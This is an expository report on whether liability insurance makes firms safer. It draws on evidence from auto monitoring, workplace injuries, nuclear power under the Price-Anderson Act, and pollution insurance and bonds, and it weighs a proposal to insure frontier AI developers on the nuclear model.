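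The monitored drivers were safer than the rest. About 64 per cent of the difference came from drivers taking more care, and the remainder from safer drivers being more likely to volunteer. The extra care didn't last. NBER's *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* (2021), a summary of the study, reports 30 per cent fewer claims during monitoring than afterwards. Few drivers signed up, and the researchers estimate that the average customer would have paid $93 to avoid being monitored. An insurer that wanted the same effect on an AI developer would probably have to monitor it for the whole policy term, and the developers that most needed monitoring might be the least willing to allow it.

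This is good evidence that monitoring reduces moral hazard, but it doesn't settle the dispute. Every driver in the study had insurance, and Abraham and Schwarcz ask whether insured people cause less harm than they would without it. On that question, Trout cites a 2004 study by Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia that found strong evidence of moral hazard when more drivers took out car insurance. Jin and Vasserman also lend some support to the argument about rivals. They estimate that if the insurer had to share its monitoring data with competitors, it would monitor fewer drivers, because it could no longer profit from what it learned.

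It is harder to tell how much insurers reduced workplace injuries. In the 1910s American states began making employers pay for injuries at work regardless of fault, and insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers. Injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, which Trout presents as a success for insurers. But the new liability would have given employers a reason to improve safety even without insurers, and machinery was also improving. Ben-Shahar and Logue point to more direct evidence that experience rating, which bases a firm's premium on its past claims, made workplaces safer, especially at larger firms. Like the driving study, though, this evidence mostly shows that premiums tied to safety work better than flat ones.

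The crash tests are a better answer to Abraham and Schwarcz, because insurers supplied something that drivers without insurance would not have bought for themselves. No driver would pay for a crash laboratory, since nearly all the benefit would go to other people, and a carmaker's ratings of its own cars would not be very credible. Insurers that cover millions of drivers get enough of the benefit to justify paying for one.

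### Which problems can insurance correct?

Trout's 2025 framework starts from this kind of case. Trout first asks what was already stopping firms from taking enough care, and then whether insurers can do anything about it.

Insurance can correct for a firm's inability to pay, for example. If the chemical company could pay only 30 per cent of the damages it caused, halving its accidents would save it $1.5 million a year, and without insurance it wouldn't buy the equipment. It would buy the equipment if the law made it insure fully and the insurer offered the $3 million discount. Harm would then be lower than with no insurance, so insurance would reduce harm even by Abraham and Schwarcz's standard.

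This argument is weaker for the largest AI developers. Trout estimates that commercial insurance can cover at most about $20 billion, which Anthropic, with $131 billion on hand, could pay itself. Neither the developer nor the insurer could cover a trillion-dollar loss. Trout finds little sign that the major developers have the ordinary problem of being unable to pay, and relies more on other reasons why they might take too little care.

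Managers often stay in a job for only a few years and answer to investors every quarter, so they have little to gain from preventing a disaster that may be decades away. A premium puts part of the cost of that disaster into this year's accounts. Managers also tend to treat very small risks as if they were zero. Insurers are better placed to take these risks seriously, partly because regulators force them to. For example, European rules require an insurer to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. A developer may also expect the government to rescue it after a disaster because the economy or the military depends on the company.

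Premiums do much less to slow the race between developers. A developer that cuts corners to release a model first has decided that the lead is worth the damages it expects to pay. A fair premium is about equal to those expected damages, so paying it in advance doesn't change the decision. To slow the race, insurers would have to do more than set prices, for example by refusing to cover any developer that falls below a minimum standard. An insurer covering several developers has some reason to do this, since it doesn't care which of them wins. Trout expects the result to be a minimum level of safety rather than the ideal level of care.

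Insurers can also add less when the victims are the firm's own customers. People who know that a product is dangerous stop buying it, so the manufacturer has a reason to improve it whether or not anyone sues. Victims who aren't customers can't apply that pressure. Hugging Face, for example, could not have protected itself by cancelling a subscription to ChatGPT. Trout therefore sees the most promise in insurance against rare, very large accidents that harm third parties.

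### What makes a risk easier to police

Even where firms take too little care, an insurer may not find it worthwhile to do much about it. It will spend more on one large policy than on a thousand small ones that add up to the same amount, because one visit to a large client can prevent a large loss. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of attention. Frontier developers are few and would need large policies, so insurers would have more reason to monitor them. With a small policy on a new kind of risk, an insurer can collect premiums and wait to see what claims come in. It can't do that if the first claim might bankrupt it, so it has to study the risk in advance or stay out of the market.

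Long delays between the harm and the claim make monitoring much less useful. Workers breathed in asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s, but the most expensive lawsuits came decades later. By then, raising a company's premium could not change what it had done, and some of the companies no longer existed. The underwriters who priced the policies had often moved on too. Some scholars think this turnover tempts underwriters to charge too little for such risks, because they get credit for the sale and their successors deal with the claims.

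Insurers decide which precautions to reward by looking at which ones prevented losses in the past. When a hazard changes quickly, that record may be out of date by the time it has enough data. This is probably the most serious difficulty with AI. Insurers do sometimes act on a danger they have never seen, if they know to look for it. In the 1990s, when people feared that computers would fail on 1 January 2000, insurers excluded the risk from their policies and pushed clients to fix their software, but they knew what the fault was and when it would occur.

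Insurance can encourage crime. A kidnapper who knows that a victim has kidnap insurance can expect a larger ransom, and some anecdotal evidence suggests that banning this insurance reduced kidnappings. Where kidnap insurance is legal, insurers have worked hard to keep it from attracting kidnappers. Security measures may also just divert criminals to someone less well protected. If one AI developer blocks a hacker who then switches to a competitor's model, the first developer's insurer saves money but the victim is no better off.

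How far insurers push firms to reduce harm also depends on the law. Insurers can't price a policy, or judge which precautions will pay for themselves, if courts keep changing what a firm owes. The choice between negligence and strict liability matters too. Courts often decide whether a firm was negligent by comparing it with the rest of its industry, so an insurer gains by bringing its worst clients up to the usual standard. But it may gain little by raising that standard, because every client that failed to keep up would then be easier to sue. Strict liability avoids this problem. An insurer may also hesitate to give safety advice, because courts can hold it liable for bad advice.

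### Engineers or lawyers

The boiler's insurer lost its reason to press for the valve when the neighbours could seldom win in court. An insurer can also make claims harder to win by spending money on legal defence. Suppose the chemical company's insurer could spend $500,000 a year on lawyers who would defeat four in five claims. Average claims would fall from $10 million to $2 million, but there would be just as many accidents. The $2 million of equipment would then save only $1 million in claims, so the insurer would have no reason to offer a discount for it.

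Employment insurance shows how this can happen. Since 1991, American insurers have sold policies that cover employers against claims of discrimination, harassment and unfair dismissal. For *Legal Intermediaries* (2015), Talesh attended four of the industry's conferences, informally interviewed 29 people there, and read the manuals insurers give their clients. Much of the advice was about winning lawsuits. Speakers warned employers against giving a formal improvement plan to a worker who had previously complained, because jurors might think the employer was preparing to fire the worker. But such a plan can also help the worker keep the job. After the Supreme Court narrowed the definition of a supervisor in 2013, consultants advised employers to have fewer supervisors and to avoid sending many employees to training that might make them look like supervisors.

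The insurers also found ways to cover punitive damages, which courts award to punish wrongdoers. About 25 states prohibit insurance for punitive damages or for deliberate wrongs. Many policies avoid these bans by applying the law of the state most favourable to the client, and some large companies buy a second policy from Bermuda. If AI developers bought similar cover, punitive damages would deter them less, even if courts awarded such damages more often.

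Some of the employment insurers' services could prevent mistreatment, including harassment training, model staff handbooks and a phone line to employment lawyers. Talesh had no data on what employers did with them, so we can't tell from the study whether the insurance increased or reduced discrimination. Talesh did find that insurers put a lot of effort into making claims easier to defend.

Insurers that cover company directors do even less to prevent harm. Their policies pay when shareholders or others sue a company's leaders, and they could demand better management in return, but they seldom do. *A Critique of Requiring Mandatory D&O Insurer Rotation*, a 2020 post on The D&O Diary, describes law professor Verstein's argument that this makes directors' insurance a source of moral hazard. The trade magazine Insurance Journal (2007) explained that insurers are reluctant because advising clients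 costs money that premiums may not cover, and nobody can be sure that the advice helps. Its benefit is harder to see than a sprinkler's, since a company that follows every rule of good management can still end up in court.

An AI developer's insurer would have to deal with both kinds of precaution. A barrier between a test environment and the internet is fairly similar to a sprinkler, because an expert can test it by trying to break through. A safety committee on the board is closer to good management, and an insurer might accept it without knowing whether it made any difference. Trout wants strict liability for AI catastrophes and laws that force companies to disclose incidents, so that insurers gain less from paying lawyers to contest claims and more from paying engineers to reduce risk. Even under strict liability, lawyers could still dispute causation.

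## What did liability insurance do for nuclear safety?

Nuclear power is the closest precedent for insuring a technology that could do more damage than its owner could pay for. American power reactors have carried liability insurance since the 1950s, and the insurers' engineers inspect them. After the one serious American accident, the insurers paid victims quickly. It is hard to tell whether the insurers made reactors safer, because a large public regulator and the industry's own inspectors also worked in the same plants.

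### Why reactors were hard to insure

In the 1950s the American government wanted private companies to build nuclear power stations. Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated in 1957 that the worst accident at a large reactor could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. Insurers had never offered any other American industry more than $15 million of cover.

A car insurer can predict next year's claims because it sees thousands of crashes. Reactors had no claims history, and there were so few of them that one accident could cost more than decades of premiums. Insurers responded by forming a pool, in which each company took a small share of every reactor's risk. In 1956 the pool offered $60 million of cover, four times the previous record. Utilities and their suppliers told Congress that they would probably stay out of the industry unless the law also limited their liability.

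In the Price-Anderson Act of September 1957, Congress limited liability for nuclear accidents. Operators had to buy $60 million of insurance, the government promised to pay up to $500 million more, and the victims of one accident could not collect more than $560 million in total. That was 8 per cent of the property damage in Brookhaven's worst-case estimate.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors, reviewed the Act for Congress in 2021. Its chairman, Hanson, approved a draft of the review in his *Notation Vote Response Sheet* (2021). American Nuclear Insurers, which manages the pool, supplied much of the review's material on insurance, so the review's praise for insurers comes partly from insurers.

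Congress gradually replaced the government's money with the industry's. From 1975 it required the operators of all large reactors to pay a retrospective premium of up to $5 million per reactor after an accident at any one of them. When the 80th large reactor got its licence in 1982, these premiums could have raised $400 million. The accident site's own policy covered another $160 million, bringing the total to $560 million, and the government's promise to operators of large reactors lapsed. Congress later raised the maximum premium several times, and in 2024 it extended the Act to 2065.

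Private insurers have not increased the coverage they offer, after adjusting for inflation. They offered $60 million in 1957, worth $546 million in 2019 prices, and $450 million in 2019. Nearly all the extra protection since 1957 has come from reactor owners promising to pay for each other's accidents.

### Who would pay today

The current amounts come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, a guide it updated in July 2025.

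| Damage to the public | Who pays |
| --- | --- |
| First $500 million | The insurance policy for the site |
| Next $15 billion | Retrospective premiums of up to about $158 million from each of 95 reactors |
| Next $750 million | A 5 per cent surcharge, about $7.9 million per reactor |
| Above about $16.3 billion | Nobody, unless Congress votes more money |

The Act commits Congress to consider further relief after a larger disaster, but doesn't say how much. If payments look likely to exceed 15 per cent of the fund, a federal court has to approve a plan for sharing out the money.

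Most of the money would also arrive slowly. Under the 2020 rules, operators owed at most about $20.5 million per reactor in any one year, so collecting the full amount would have taken six to seven years. The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that operators pay an equal share for every reactor of at least 100 megawatts. An operator therefore owes the same amount for someone else's accident whether its own reactor is run well or badly.

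In 2020, the United States had $13.4 billion in private money available for nuclear liability claims, more than the next ten countries combined. China, which was building reactors faster than any other country, had $48 million.

### One policy for everyone involved

Dozens of companies design, build and maintain a reactor, and after an accident victims may not know which of them was at fault. In the United States, the operator's insurance pays on behalf of whichever company is liable. Lawyers call this economic channelling, because victims may still sue a supplier but the money comes from the operator's cover. If every supplier bought its own policy instead, one accident could lead to claims on many policies from the same insurer, so each insurer would offer less cover.

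The Act also includes a form of strict liability. After a very severe release of radiation, which the law calls an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, operators and insurers give up most of their usual defences. Victims then have to prove only their loss and that the radiation caused it. The NRC has never declared such an occurrence, so this provision is untested.

Most other nuclear countries use legal channelling, which bars victims from suing anyone except the operator. Two treaties set the rules. The Paris Convention of 1960 has mainly western European members, and the Vienna Convention of 1963 is open to all countries. Both impose strict liability, require operators to have insurance or other funds, and normally send all claims to the courts of the country where the accident happened. They differ mostly in how much money they require. Since 2022 the revised Paris Convention has required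 operators to have at least €700 million available, and a related treaty uses public money to raise the total to €1.5 billion. The revised Vienna Convention requires about $400 million, part of which the state may provide.

A third treaty, the Convention on Supplementary Compensation, came into force in 2015. It is open to members of either older treaty and to countries with similar laws, including the United States. After a large accident, its members contribute to a shared fund. The fund would provide only about $57 million for an accident in America. The treaty matters more to American companies that sell reactors abroad, and the Department of Energy's *Price-Anderson Act Report to Congress* (2023) calls compliance with it vital to those exports.

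Investors can still worry about being sued. In July 2026, a $40 billion plan for Japan to help finance small reactors in Tennessee and Alabama ran into trouble because the Japanese lenders feared they would be liable for a meltdown. American officials had promised them they would not be, but only verbally, according to nuclear-news' *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026).

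### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

In March 1979, part of a reactor's core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. When the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area, the insurers opened a claims office within 24 hours. They gave evacuated families money for food and lodging and asked them to return whatever they didn't spend. Families returned several thousand dollars. The insurers later paid more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages.

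Litigation went on until 2003. The insurers paid about $71 million, including $42 million to claimants and $29 million in expenses. This was below the site policy's $140 million limit, so the other reactor owners paid nothing.

The clean-up was a far greater burden on the reactor's owner than the lawsuits were. It took about 12 years and cost $973 million, nearly 14 times what the insurers paid for liability. Other operators could see that a meltdown would ruin a very expensive asset even if no neighbour sued. The NRC afterwards began requiring insurance for clean-up costs, and each site must now carry at least $1.06 billion in coverage.

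The Fukushima accident in March 2011 was much larger. Three reactors melted down after an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the plant's cooling systems. Hanson's review puts the damage at more than $200 billion, counting decontamination, replacement electricity, support for evacuees and lost reputation.

Japanese law made the operator, Tokyo Electric Power, strictly and exclusively liable, with no upper limit. But it required the company to have only about $1 billion of cover for the plant, and private insurers had excluded earthquakes and tsunamis, so the government paid that sum under a separate agreement. The company could not pay the rest of the compensation. Japan set up a public body to compensate victims, funded by the country's nuclear utilities and by ¥5 trillion ($60 billion) in government bonds. In 2012 the state took control of the company.

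Unlimited liability had not ensured that there was enough money to cover the $200 billion in costs. The American system would have provided more than Japan's insurance did, but its $16 billion would have covered only 8 per cent of the total.

### The inspectors

According to Hanson's review, American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) represents 23 insurance companies. ANI's engineers examine reactors from design through operation, according to its *Engineering for Safety*. They gather information for setting premiums, recommend ways to prevent accidents and limit damage, and help investigate claims. ANI's *Engineering* adds that the staff include experts in reactor operation and radiation protection, who also review unusual events and planned changes to a plant.

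A 1980 paper, *Role of American Nuclear Insurers in reducing occupational radiation exposure*, explains that the insurers' inspectors concentrated on a plant's programmes and management, to complement the regulator's inspections. They worried about claims for routine exposure to radiation, which seemed an increasingly likely source of losses. This is to be expected, since an insurer has as much reason to prevent a series of modest claims as a rare disaster with the same expected cost.

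The insurers base a reactor's premium on its type, size, location and containment, then add a charge or discount for its operating record. This adjustment, which they call the Engineering Rating Factor, depends on how the plant's radioactive releases, regulatory compliance and abnormal events compare with those of other insured reactors. Size and location usually affect the premium most, and an operator can do little about either once the plant is running.

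The discount can't be a strong incentive, because the whole premium is small. In 2025 the average annual premium for a site with one reactor was $1.1 million. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling electricity at $40 a megawatt-hour takes in $960,000 a day, so a shutdown of just over a day loses about as much revenue as a year's liability insurance costs.

The refund system weakens the incentive further. About three-quarters of each premium goes into a reserve for claims. Ten years later the insurers return part of it, depending on the whole industry's claims record. By 2018 they had returned $782 million, about 62 per cent of what policyholders had paid into the reserve up to 2008. An operator that avoids a claim therefore shares most of the benefit with the other policyholders.

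The reserve also reduces the insurers' potential loss below the policy limit. From 2009 to 2017, policyholders paid about $640 million into it. Before deductions for claims, that was enough to pay one full $450 million policy without using the insurers' own capital. The insurers would lose the investment income they are allowed to keep on that money, but the operators would have funded the payout.

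The remaining quarter of the premiums pays for the engineers, administration, state taxes, brokers' commissions and profit. In 2017 it came to about $27 million for the whole industry. That year the NRC had more than 3,000 staff and a budget of roughly $900 million, about 90 per cent of which it recovered in fees from the companies it regulated. The nuclear industry therefore pays for most of its own oversight, but through licence fees to a public agency. According to GlobalSpec, the NRC inspects even high-performing reactors for thousands of hours a year.

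Two other private bodies matter at least as much as the liability insurers. The first is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders. Its cover for damage to the plants themselves includes the compulsory clean-up insurance, and in 2019 it also reinsured 27 per cent of the liability risk. NEIL uses employed and contract nuclear engineers to help prevent losses, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *AM Best Affirms Credit Ratings of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited*. If it runs short of money, it can charge each member ten times that member's annual premium, though it has never done so. Members have much more at stake than a discount on liability insurance, because they would pay for one another's ruined reactors.

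The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is an industry body, not an insurer. American utilities founded it in 1979, after Three Mile Island. Teams that include staff on loan from other utilities inspect each plant about every two years and give it a confidential grade. The utility's chief executive has to answer for that grade in front of other chief executives. Around 2010, INPO had roughly 400 staff and a budget of about $100 million. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, points out that Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) requires its members to belong to INPO. A utility that left INPO would therefore also lose its property insurance.

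### How much safety came from insurance?

American reactors became much more reliable after 1979. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by 2000. Liability insurance was probably not the main cause, because insurers had already been covering reactors for more than twenty years when the improvement began. The more likely causes are the changes made after Three Mile Island, when the NRC tightened its rules and the industry created INPO.

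Insurers barely changed their prices after the accident. Total liability premiums rose by 13 per cent in 1980, but the policy limit had just risen by about as much, so a dollar of cover cost roughly the same as before. Premiums climbed steeply later in the 1980s, but by then more reactors were operating and personal injury suits had multiplied.

According to Hanson's review, 19 of the 31 American boiling-water reactors had the same containment design as the reactors in the Fukushima accident. One member left the American insurance pool, but the accident did not change premiums or reserves. The NRC, by contrast, required plants to prepare for a long loss of power and to install more reliable vents. The industry stationed backup equipment at its plants and opened two emergency depots, in Memphis and Phoenix. The insurers may have kept prices steady because they were relying on public regulation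 to deal with the danger, which would be a reasonable business decision.

The case that INPO changed how utilities behave is stronger. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1996) describes what happened at Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had warned the owner for years about how it ran the plant, but the owner did not heed the warnings. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took the unusual step of sharing its warnings with the company's board and the NRC, and the two top executives lost their jobs. INPO's confidential grade had not changed how the managers ran the plant, and INPO could force them out only after the regulator had closed it.

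Rees's title refers to the industry's belief that another meltdown anywhere would threaten every reactor. Retrospective premiums add a little to this fear. Hanson's review puts the chance of core damage at 5 per cent over ten years, a figure that makes sense for the fleet as a whole. If every such accident triggered the full payment, each reactor would pay an average of about $790,000 a year. The real average is lower because an accident like Three Mile Island would trigger no payment. Operators have far more to lose if the public turns against nuclear power and the government closes their plants.

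*Insurance and the public–private management of risk at US commercial nuclear power plants* (Gudgel, 2023) treats the system as a partnership between government, insurers and power companies. This seems the fairest description. Insurers probably gave some useful advice, and NEIL made it harder for power companies to ignore INPO. Nobody has measured how safe the same reactors would have been without insurers, but the staffing, prices and sequence of events all suggest that most of the improvement in safety came from the NRC and INPO.

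In March 2026 the NRC approved a leaner inspection programme, according to the American Nuclear Society. *Nuclear Regulatory Reform Beyond the Permitting Bill* (Finan, 2026) describes bills before Congress on the agency's staffing and procedures. If the agency inspects less, that may provide a better test of whether insurers are willing to inspect more.

### Is the limit on liability a subsidy?

Critics say the Price-Anderson Act subsidises nuclear power by letting operators impose a risk they don't pay for. *Nuclear Power* (2026), from the free-market think tank AIER, argues that market conditions should determine both insurance and safety. On this view, an operator's failure to get enough insurance is important information about its technology, and the government shouldn't hide it.

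Economists usually measure the subsidy as the average yearly damage above the limit. With a limit of $16 billion, a $200 billion accident would leave $184 billion unpaid. If each reactor had a 1-in-a-million chance of such an accident every year, the subsidy would be worth $184,000 per reactor per year. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, it would be worth $18.4 million.

Published estimates of the subsidy from capping reactor operators' liability vary widely. In 1990 Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $22 million per reactor per year under the rules Congress had adopted in 1988. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected their calculation in 1998 and got $2.3 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000, less than 1 per cent of the cost of nuclear electricity. Horst later tried to correct this literature in *The Economics of Nuclear Power*,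 using a model that includes regulators, operators, insurers and consumers. There have been too few accidents for any of these methods to estimate the worst cases reliably.

The NRC replies that the Act has cost the public almost nothing. This is true of government spending, but that doesn't include the risk that people who live near a reactor will go uncompensated after an accident.

Trout's better reply is that bankruptcy limits liability anyway, so victims are better off with a guaranteed $16 billion than with an unlimited claim against a company that has much less. This supports making the industry contribute to a fund, but it doesn't explain why victims should lose their claim to the operator's other assets. Germany made its operators liable without limit, and they still arranged $2.8 billion of cover, the second-largest total in the world. The limit may have been necessary to get American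 companies to build reactors in 1957, but it is less clear that they still need it.

### Could the same system work for AI?

Trout's 2024 paper proposes adapting the nuclear system to frontier developers. It would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Lawmakers might define them by the size of the loss, the kind of technical failure, the type of threat (such as a biological weapon), or the damage to critical infrastructure. Ordinary law would continue to cover smaller harms.

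The developer's liability for these events would be strict and exclusive, so insurers wouldn't face claims under many policies for the same event. It would also be limited, to keep insurance affordable. Trout would set the limit well above what a developer could pay from its own assets and require the developer to buy insurance. Trout argues that a limit much higher than about $200 billion would reduce how much AI companies do without making them more careful. Even a $200 billion limit would be ten times the $20 billion that Trout now thinks commercial insurers could cover.

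Trout expects insurers to form a pool, as they did for reactors, because no single company could take on the risk. A pool would have no rivals to profit from the safety research it funded. It could also model how accidents happen, inspect developers, give advice and lobby for stricter rules. Trout doesn't expect this to replace regulation. The nuclear record gives reason to doubt how much a pool would do. American Nuclear Insurers has had no competitor for its liability policies, yet less than a quarter of its premiums could go to engineering, and its prices hardly changed after two meltdowns.

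Strict and exclusive liability may not prevent high legal costs. From 1957 to 2018, the nuclear insurers handled claims over 243 alleged incidents and paid out $522 million, of which about $371 million went on expenses such as legal defence. The insurers say that most of the large class actions had no merit. But people claiming for small doses of radiation still had to prove what had caused their illness, and many people claiming against an AI developer would likewise have to prove what had caused their harm.

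A specialist insurer would have only a few frontier developers to inspect, but their products are much harder to assess than reactors. All American power reactors in 2020 were water-cooled, and many had been running for decades. Engineers know the physics and can estimate the chance of a meltdown by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and generators. AI developers replace their models within months, and nobody has comparable failure rates for the models' internal workings. Even new kinds of reactor cause difficulty for insurers. Rispoli (2026) warns in *Insuring Small Modular Nuclear Reactors* that existing insurance requirements suit large conventional plants and that developers of new designs need to involve underwriters early.

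A reactor also stays in one place. In 2020 there were 94 reactors at 56 sites, each with one licensed operator. An AI model can run in many data centres at once, and a thief or a customer may run a copy without the developer's safeguards. If the developer were exclusively liable, the law would protect whoever removed the safeguards unless it made an exception.

Utilities could share safety information without losing customers because they had local monopolies for most of INPO's early years. AI developers compete for the same customers and race to release better models. They also have no equivalent of the NRC, which closed the Peach Bottom plant after private warnings failed.

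## Did insurance requirements reduce pollution?

Pollution is a better test of whether insurance prevents accidents than nuclear power, where serious accidents are too rare to tell. Thousands of firms store fuel, drill wells or discharge waste water, and governments have made some of them buy insurance but not others, so economists can compare the two groups. In the most favourable studies, leaks or violations fell by a fifth to three-quarters. But at least one large study found that insurance made firms less careful, and American insurers spent years trying to avoid covering pollution.

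### How insurers stopped covering pollution

In the late 1960s, a factory's ordinary liability policy usually covered pollution, including harm that built up gradually. Insurers soon saw how much this could cost them, and in 1970 they began to exclude pollution unless the release was "sudden and accidental". Under that wording, a policy would cover a burst tank but not one that had dripped for ten years. Some courts then decided that "sudden" could mean unexpected, so insurers still had to pay for many slow leaks.

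In 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law, which made companies pay to clean up old waste sites even if they had dumped the waste legally. Suppose a factory buried solvents in 1960 and paid a small premium that year for liability insurance. Two decades later the government could bill the factory for millions of dollars, and the factory could pass the bill to its 1960 insurer. By then it was too late for the insurer to charge more or tell the factory to put the solvents somewhere else. In 1986 insurers added a much broader exclusion to the standard policy, ending coverage for nearly all pollution. Some insurers are now adding similar exclusions for AI.

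*Environmental Risk Management Through Insurance*, a 1987 article, describes London insurers developing separate policies for gradual pollution in 1976 and a few American insurers offering them by 1980. Most insurers stopped selling them in the mid-1980s, just as regulators were starting to require such cover. Specialist policies later returned in a narrower form, typically covering a named site and only claims that the client reported while the policy was running. This let the insurer reconsider the price every year, but a client whose policy had lapsed had no cover if someone then discovered an old leak.

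### Fuel tanks in Michigan and Illinois

The strongest evidence that insurance can reduce pollution comes from filling stations. Most of their underground tanks were once made of bare steel, which can rust and leak fuel into drinking water. In 1988 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required tank owners to show they could pay at least $1 million for the clean-up and damage from a leak. Many stations were small businesses, and a bad leak could cost more than the station would ever earn.

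Private insurance was scarce and expensive, so many states set up funds that owners could join instead. A station typically paid $100 a year per tank, and a fuel tax of about one cent a gallon covered most claims. The fee was the same for a new fibreglass tank as for a rusting steel one.

By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund going. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared leaks in the two states from 1990 to 2003, with Indiana, which also kept its fund, as a further check. The data covered about 236,000 tanks.

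Private insurers charged much more for tanks that were likely to leak. In 2004 one large insurer's basic premium ranged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. In 1997 another insurer refused to cover a typical bare steel system from 1975. For a station with three 25-year-old tanks, replacing them cut the year's premium by about $3,300, a saving that an owner in Illinois did not get. Replacing the tanks a year early cost roughly $2,700, mostly in interest, so it was worth doing before they leaked.

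| State | Leaks per 100 facilities a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 facilities a year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois (state fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana (state fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 facilities than Illinois's did. Yin and colleagues attribute this difference to the switch to private insurance and estimate that it prevented about 3,200 leaks over eight years, saving $400 million in clean-up costs. The estimate may be somewhat too high, because Michigan started with older tanks and more leaks and so had more room to improve. If Michigan's rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have been 3.50. By that measure, the switch cut the rate by 0.94, or more than a quarter, and prevented about 2,000 leaks.

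About half of the extra improvement came from stations that stayed open, and the rest came from the closure of stations that were especially likely to leak. Roughly the same share of stations closed in both states, but those that closed in Michigan had worse records.

Privately insured owners might have hidden leaks to avoid paying higher premiums. Yin and colleagues can't rule this out, but think it unlikely. An owner who failed to report a suspected leak could be fined $11,000 a day, and officials required an inspection for leaks whenever an owner removed a tank. Buyers also usually tested the soil before buying a station.

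The study compares private insurance with subsidised public insurance rather than with no insurance, which limits its bearing on the argument between Trout and the sceptics. Some of the improvement in Michigan must have come from undoing the moral hazard the state fund had created. But without any insurance, many stations would have escaped their bills by going bankrupt. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, argue that insurance can lead small firms to take the right amount of care when neither fines after a leak nor rules about managing risk would.

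Regulators also helped Michigan's insurers a great deal. The EPA required owners of old tanks to install leak detection by 1993 and corrosion protection by 1998. State inspectors in Michigan and Illinois checked 30 to 40 per cent of tanks a year. Leaks fell by nearly half in the two states without private insurance, probably in large part because of the federal rules. The switch to private insurance accounts for between a quarter and two-fifths of Michigan's total improvement, depending on which estimate is right.

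### Drilling bonds in Texas

When an oil or gas well stops producing, its operator is supposed to plug it. If the operator goes bankrupt first, it leaves an "orphan well", which can contaminate groundwater until the state plugs it. In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring all operators to provide financial security, usually a bond. A bond is a promise by another company, called a surety, to pay the state a fixed sum if the operator doesn't meet its obligations. The operator pays the surety a yearly premium.

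Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, measured the effects of the bond requirement. Each operator had to comply when it renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months, so operators could not choose to comply later. Boomhower could therefore compare firms that already had bonds with similar firms that did not yet need them.

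Many small operators left the industry. According to the *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*, 28 per cent of the smallest fifth of firms left that year, up from about 17 per cent the year before. Among the largest fifth, the figure stayed at 7 per cent. The number of orphan wells left by departing firms fell from about 16 a month to about three. Violations of water protection rules fell by about a quarter.

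Boomhower also found that blowouts (uncontrolled releases of oil or gas) per active drilling rig fell by 69 per cent. Using Louisiana as a comparison reduces the estimate to 51 per cent. This result is less secure than the others because many blowout records do not clearly identify the operator, so Boomhower could not check whether the improvement came from the firms that the law affected most.

According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), premiums depended on an operator's safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage. The small firms with the worst records left the market, and production moved to larger firms that followed the rules.

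The bonds had this effect even though they were far too small to pay for the damage. In fiscal 2015 Texas collected an average of $2,707 in bond money for each abandoned well and spent about $17,000 on each one it plugged, according to the law firm Graves Dougherty Hearon & Moody. Ho found in *Managing Environmental Liability* that required bonds would not cover the average cost of plugging an orphan well in 11 of 13 American states. The gap is even wider on federal land, where Taxpayers for Common Sense (2026) reports an average bond of $2,122 per well in 2019, against an estimated clean-up cost of $71,000. The federal government has since raised its minimum bonds, but a proposed rule would return them to their 1951 and 1960 levels.

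A small bond can probably have such a large effect because an operator can't get a licence without one. A surety that doubts an operator's finances can refuse to deal with it or demand collateral, which keeps out the firms most likely to abandon their wells. This is useful evidence for requiring AI developers to prove that they can pay for harm. It is weaker evidence for liability insurance, because an operator normally has to repay whatever its surety pays out, so a bond creates much less moral hazard than an insurance policy.

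Trout cites the Texas study as evidence that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes, but notes that economists disagree about whether to require insurance or a minimum amount of assets. In some models, an asset requirement works better if the firm mostly controls how likely an accident is, and insurance works better if the firm mostly controls how much damage an accident does.

### Conflicting results from China

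Different parts of China introduced pollution liability insurance at different times, giving economists another chance to measure its effects. In *New evidence of moral hazard*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2022) used detailed data on a large number of firms to compare them before and after these policies arrived. They found that firms put significantly less effort into treating their polluted water afterward, though the effect was weaker where officials supervised firms strictly.

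Other researchers found the opposite. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Environmental Pollution Liability Insurance of Health Risk and Corporate Environmental Performance*, studied companies in heavily polluting industries whose shares trade on Chinese stock exchanges. They identified the insured companies from a published list and found that insurance improved environmental performance, especially at companies that attracted more public attention. *Environmental pollution liability insurance pilot policy and enterprise green transformation* also found benefits among listed companies after a pilot scheme that began in 2008.

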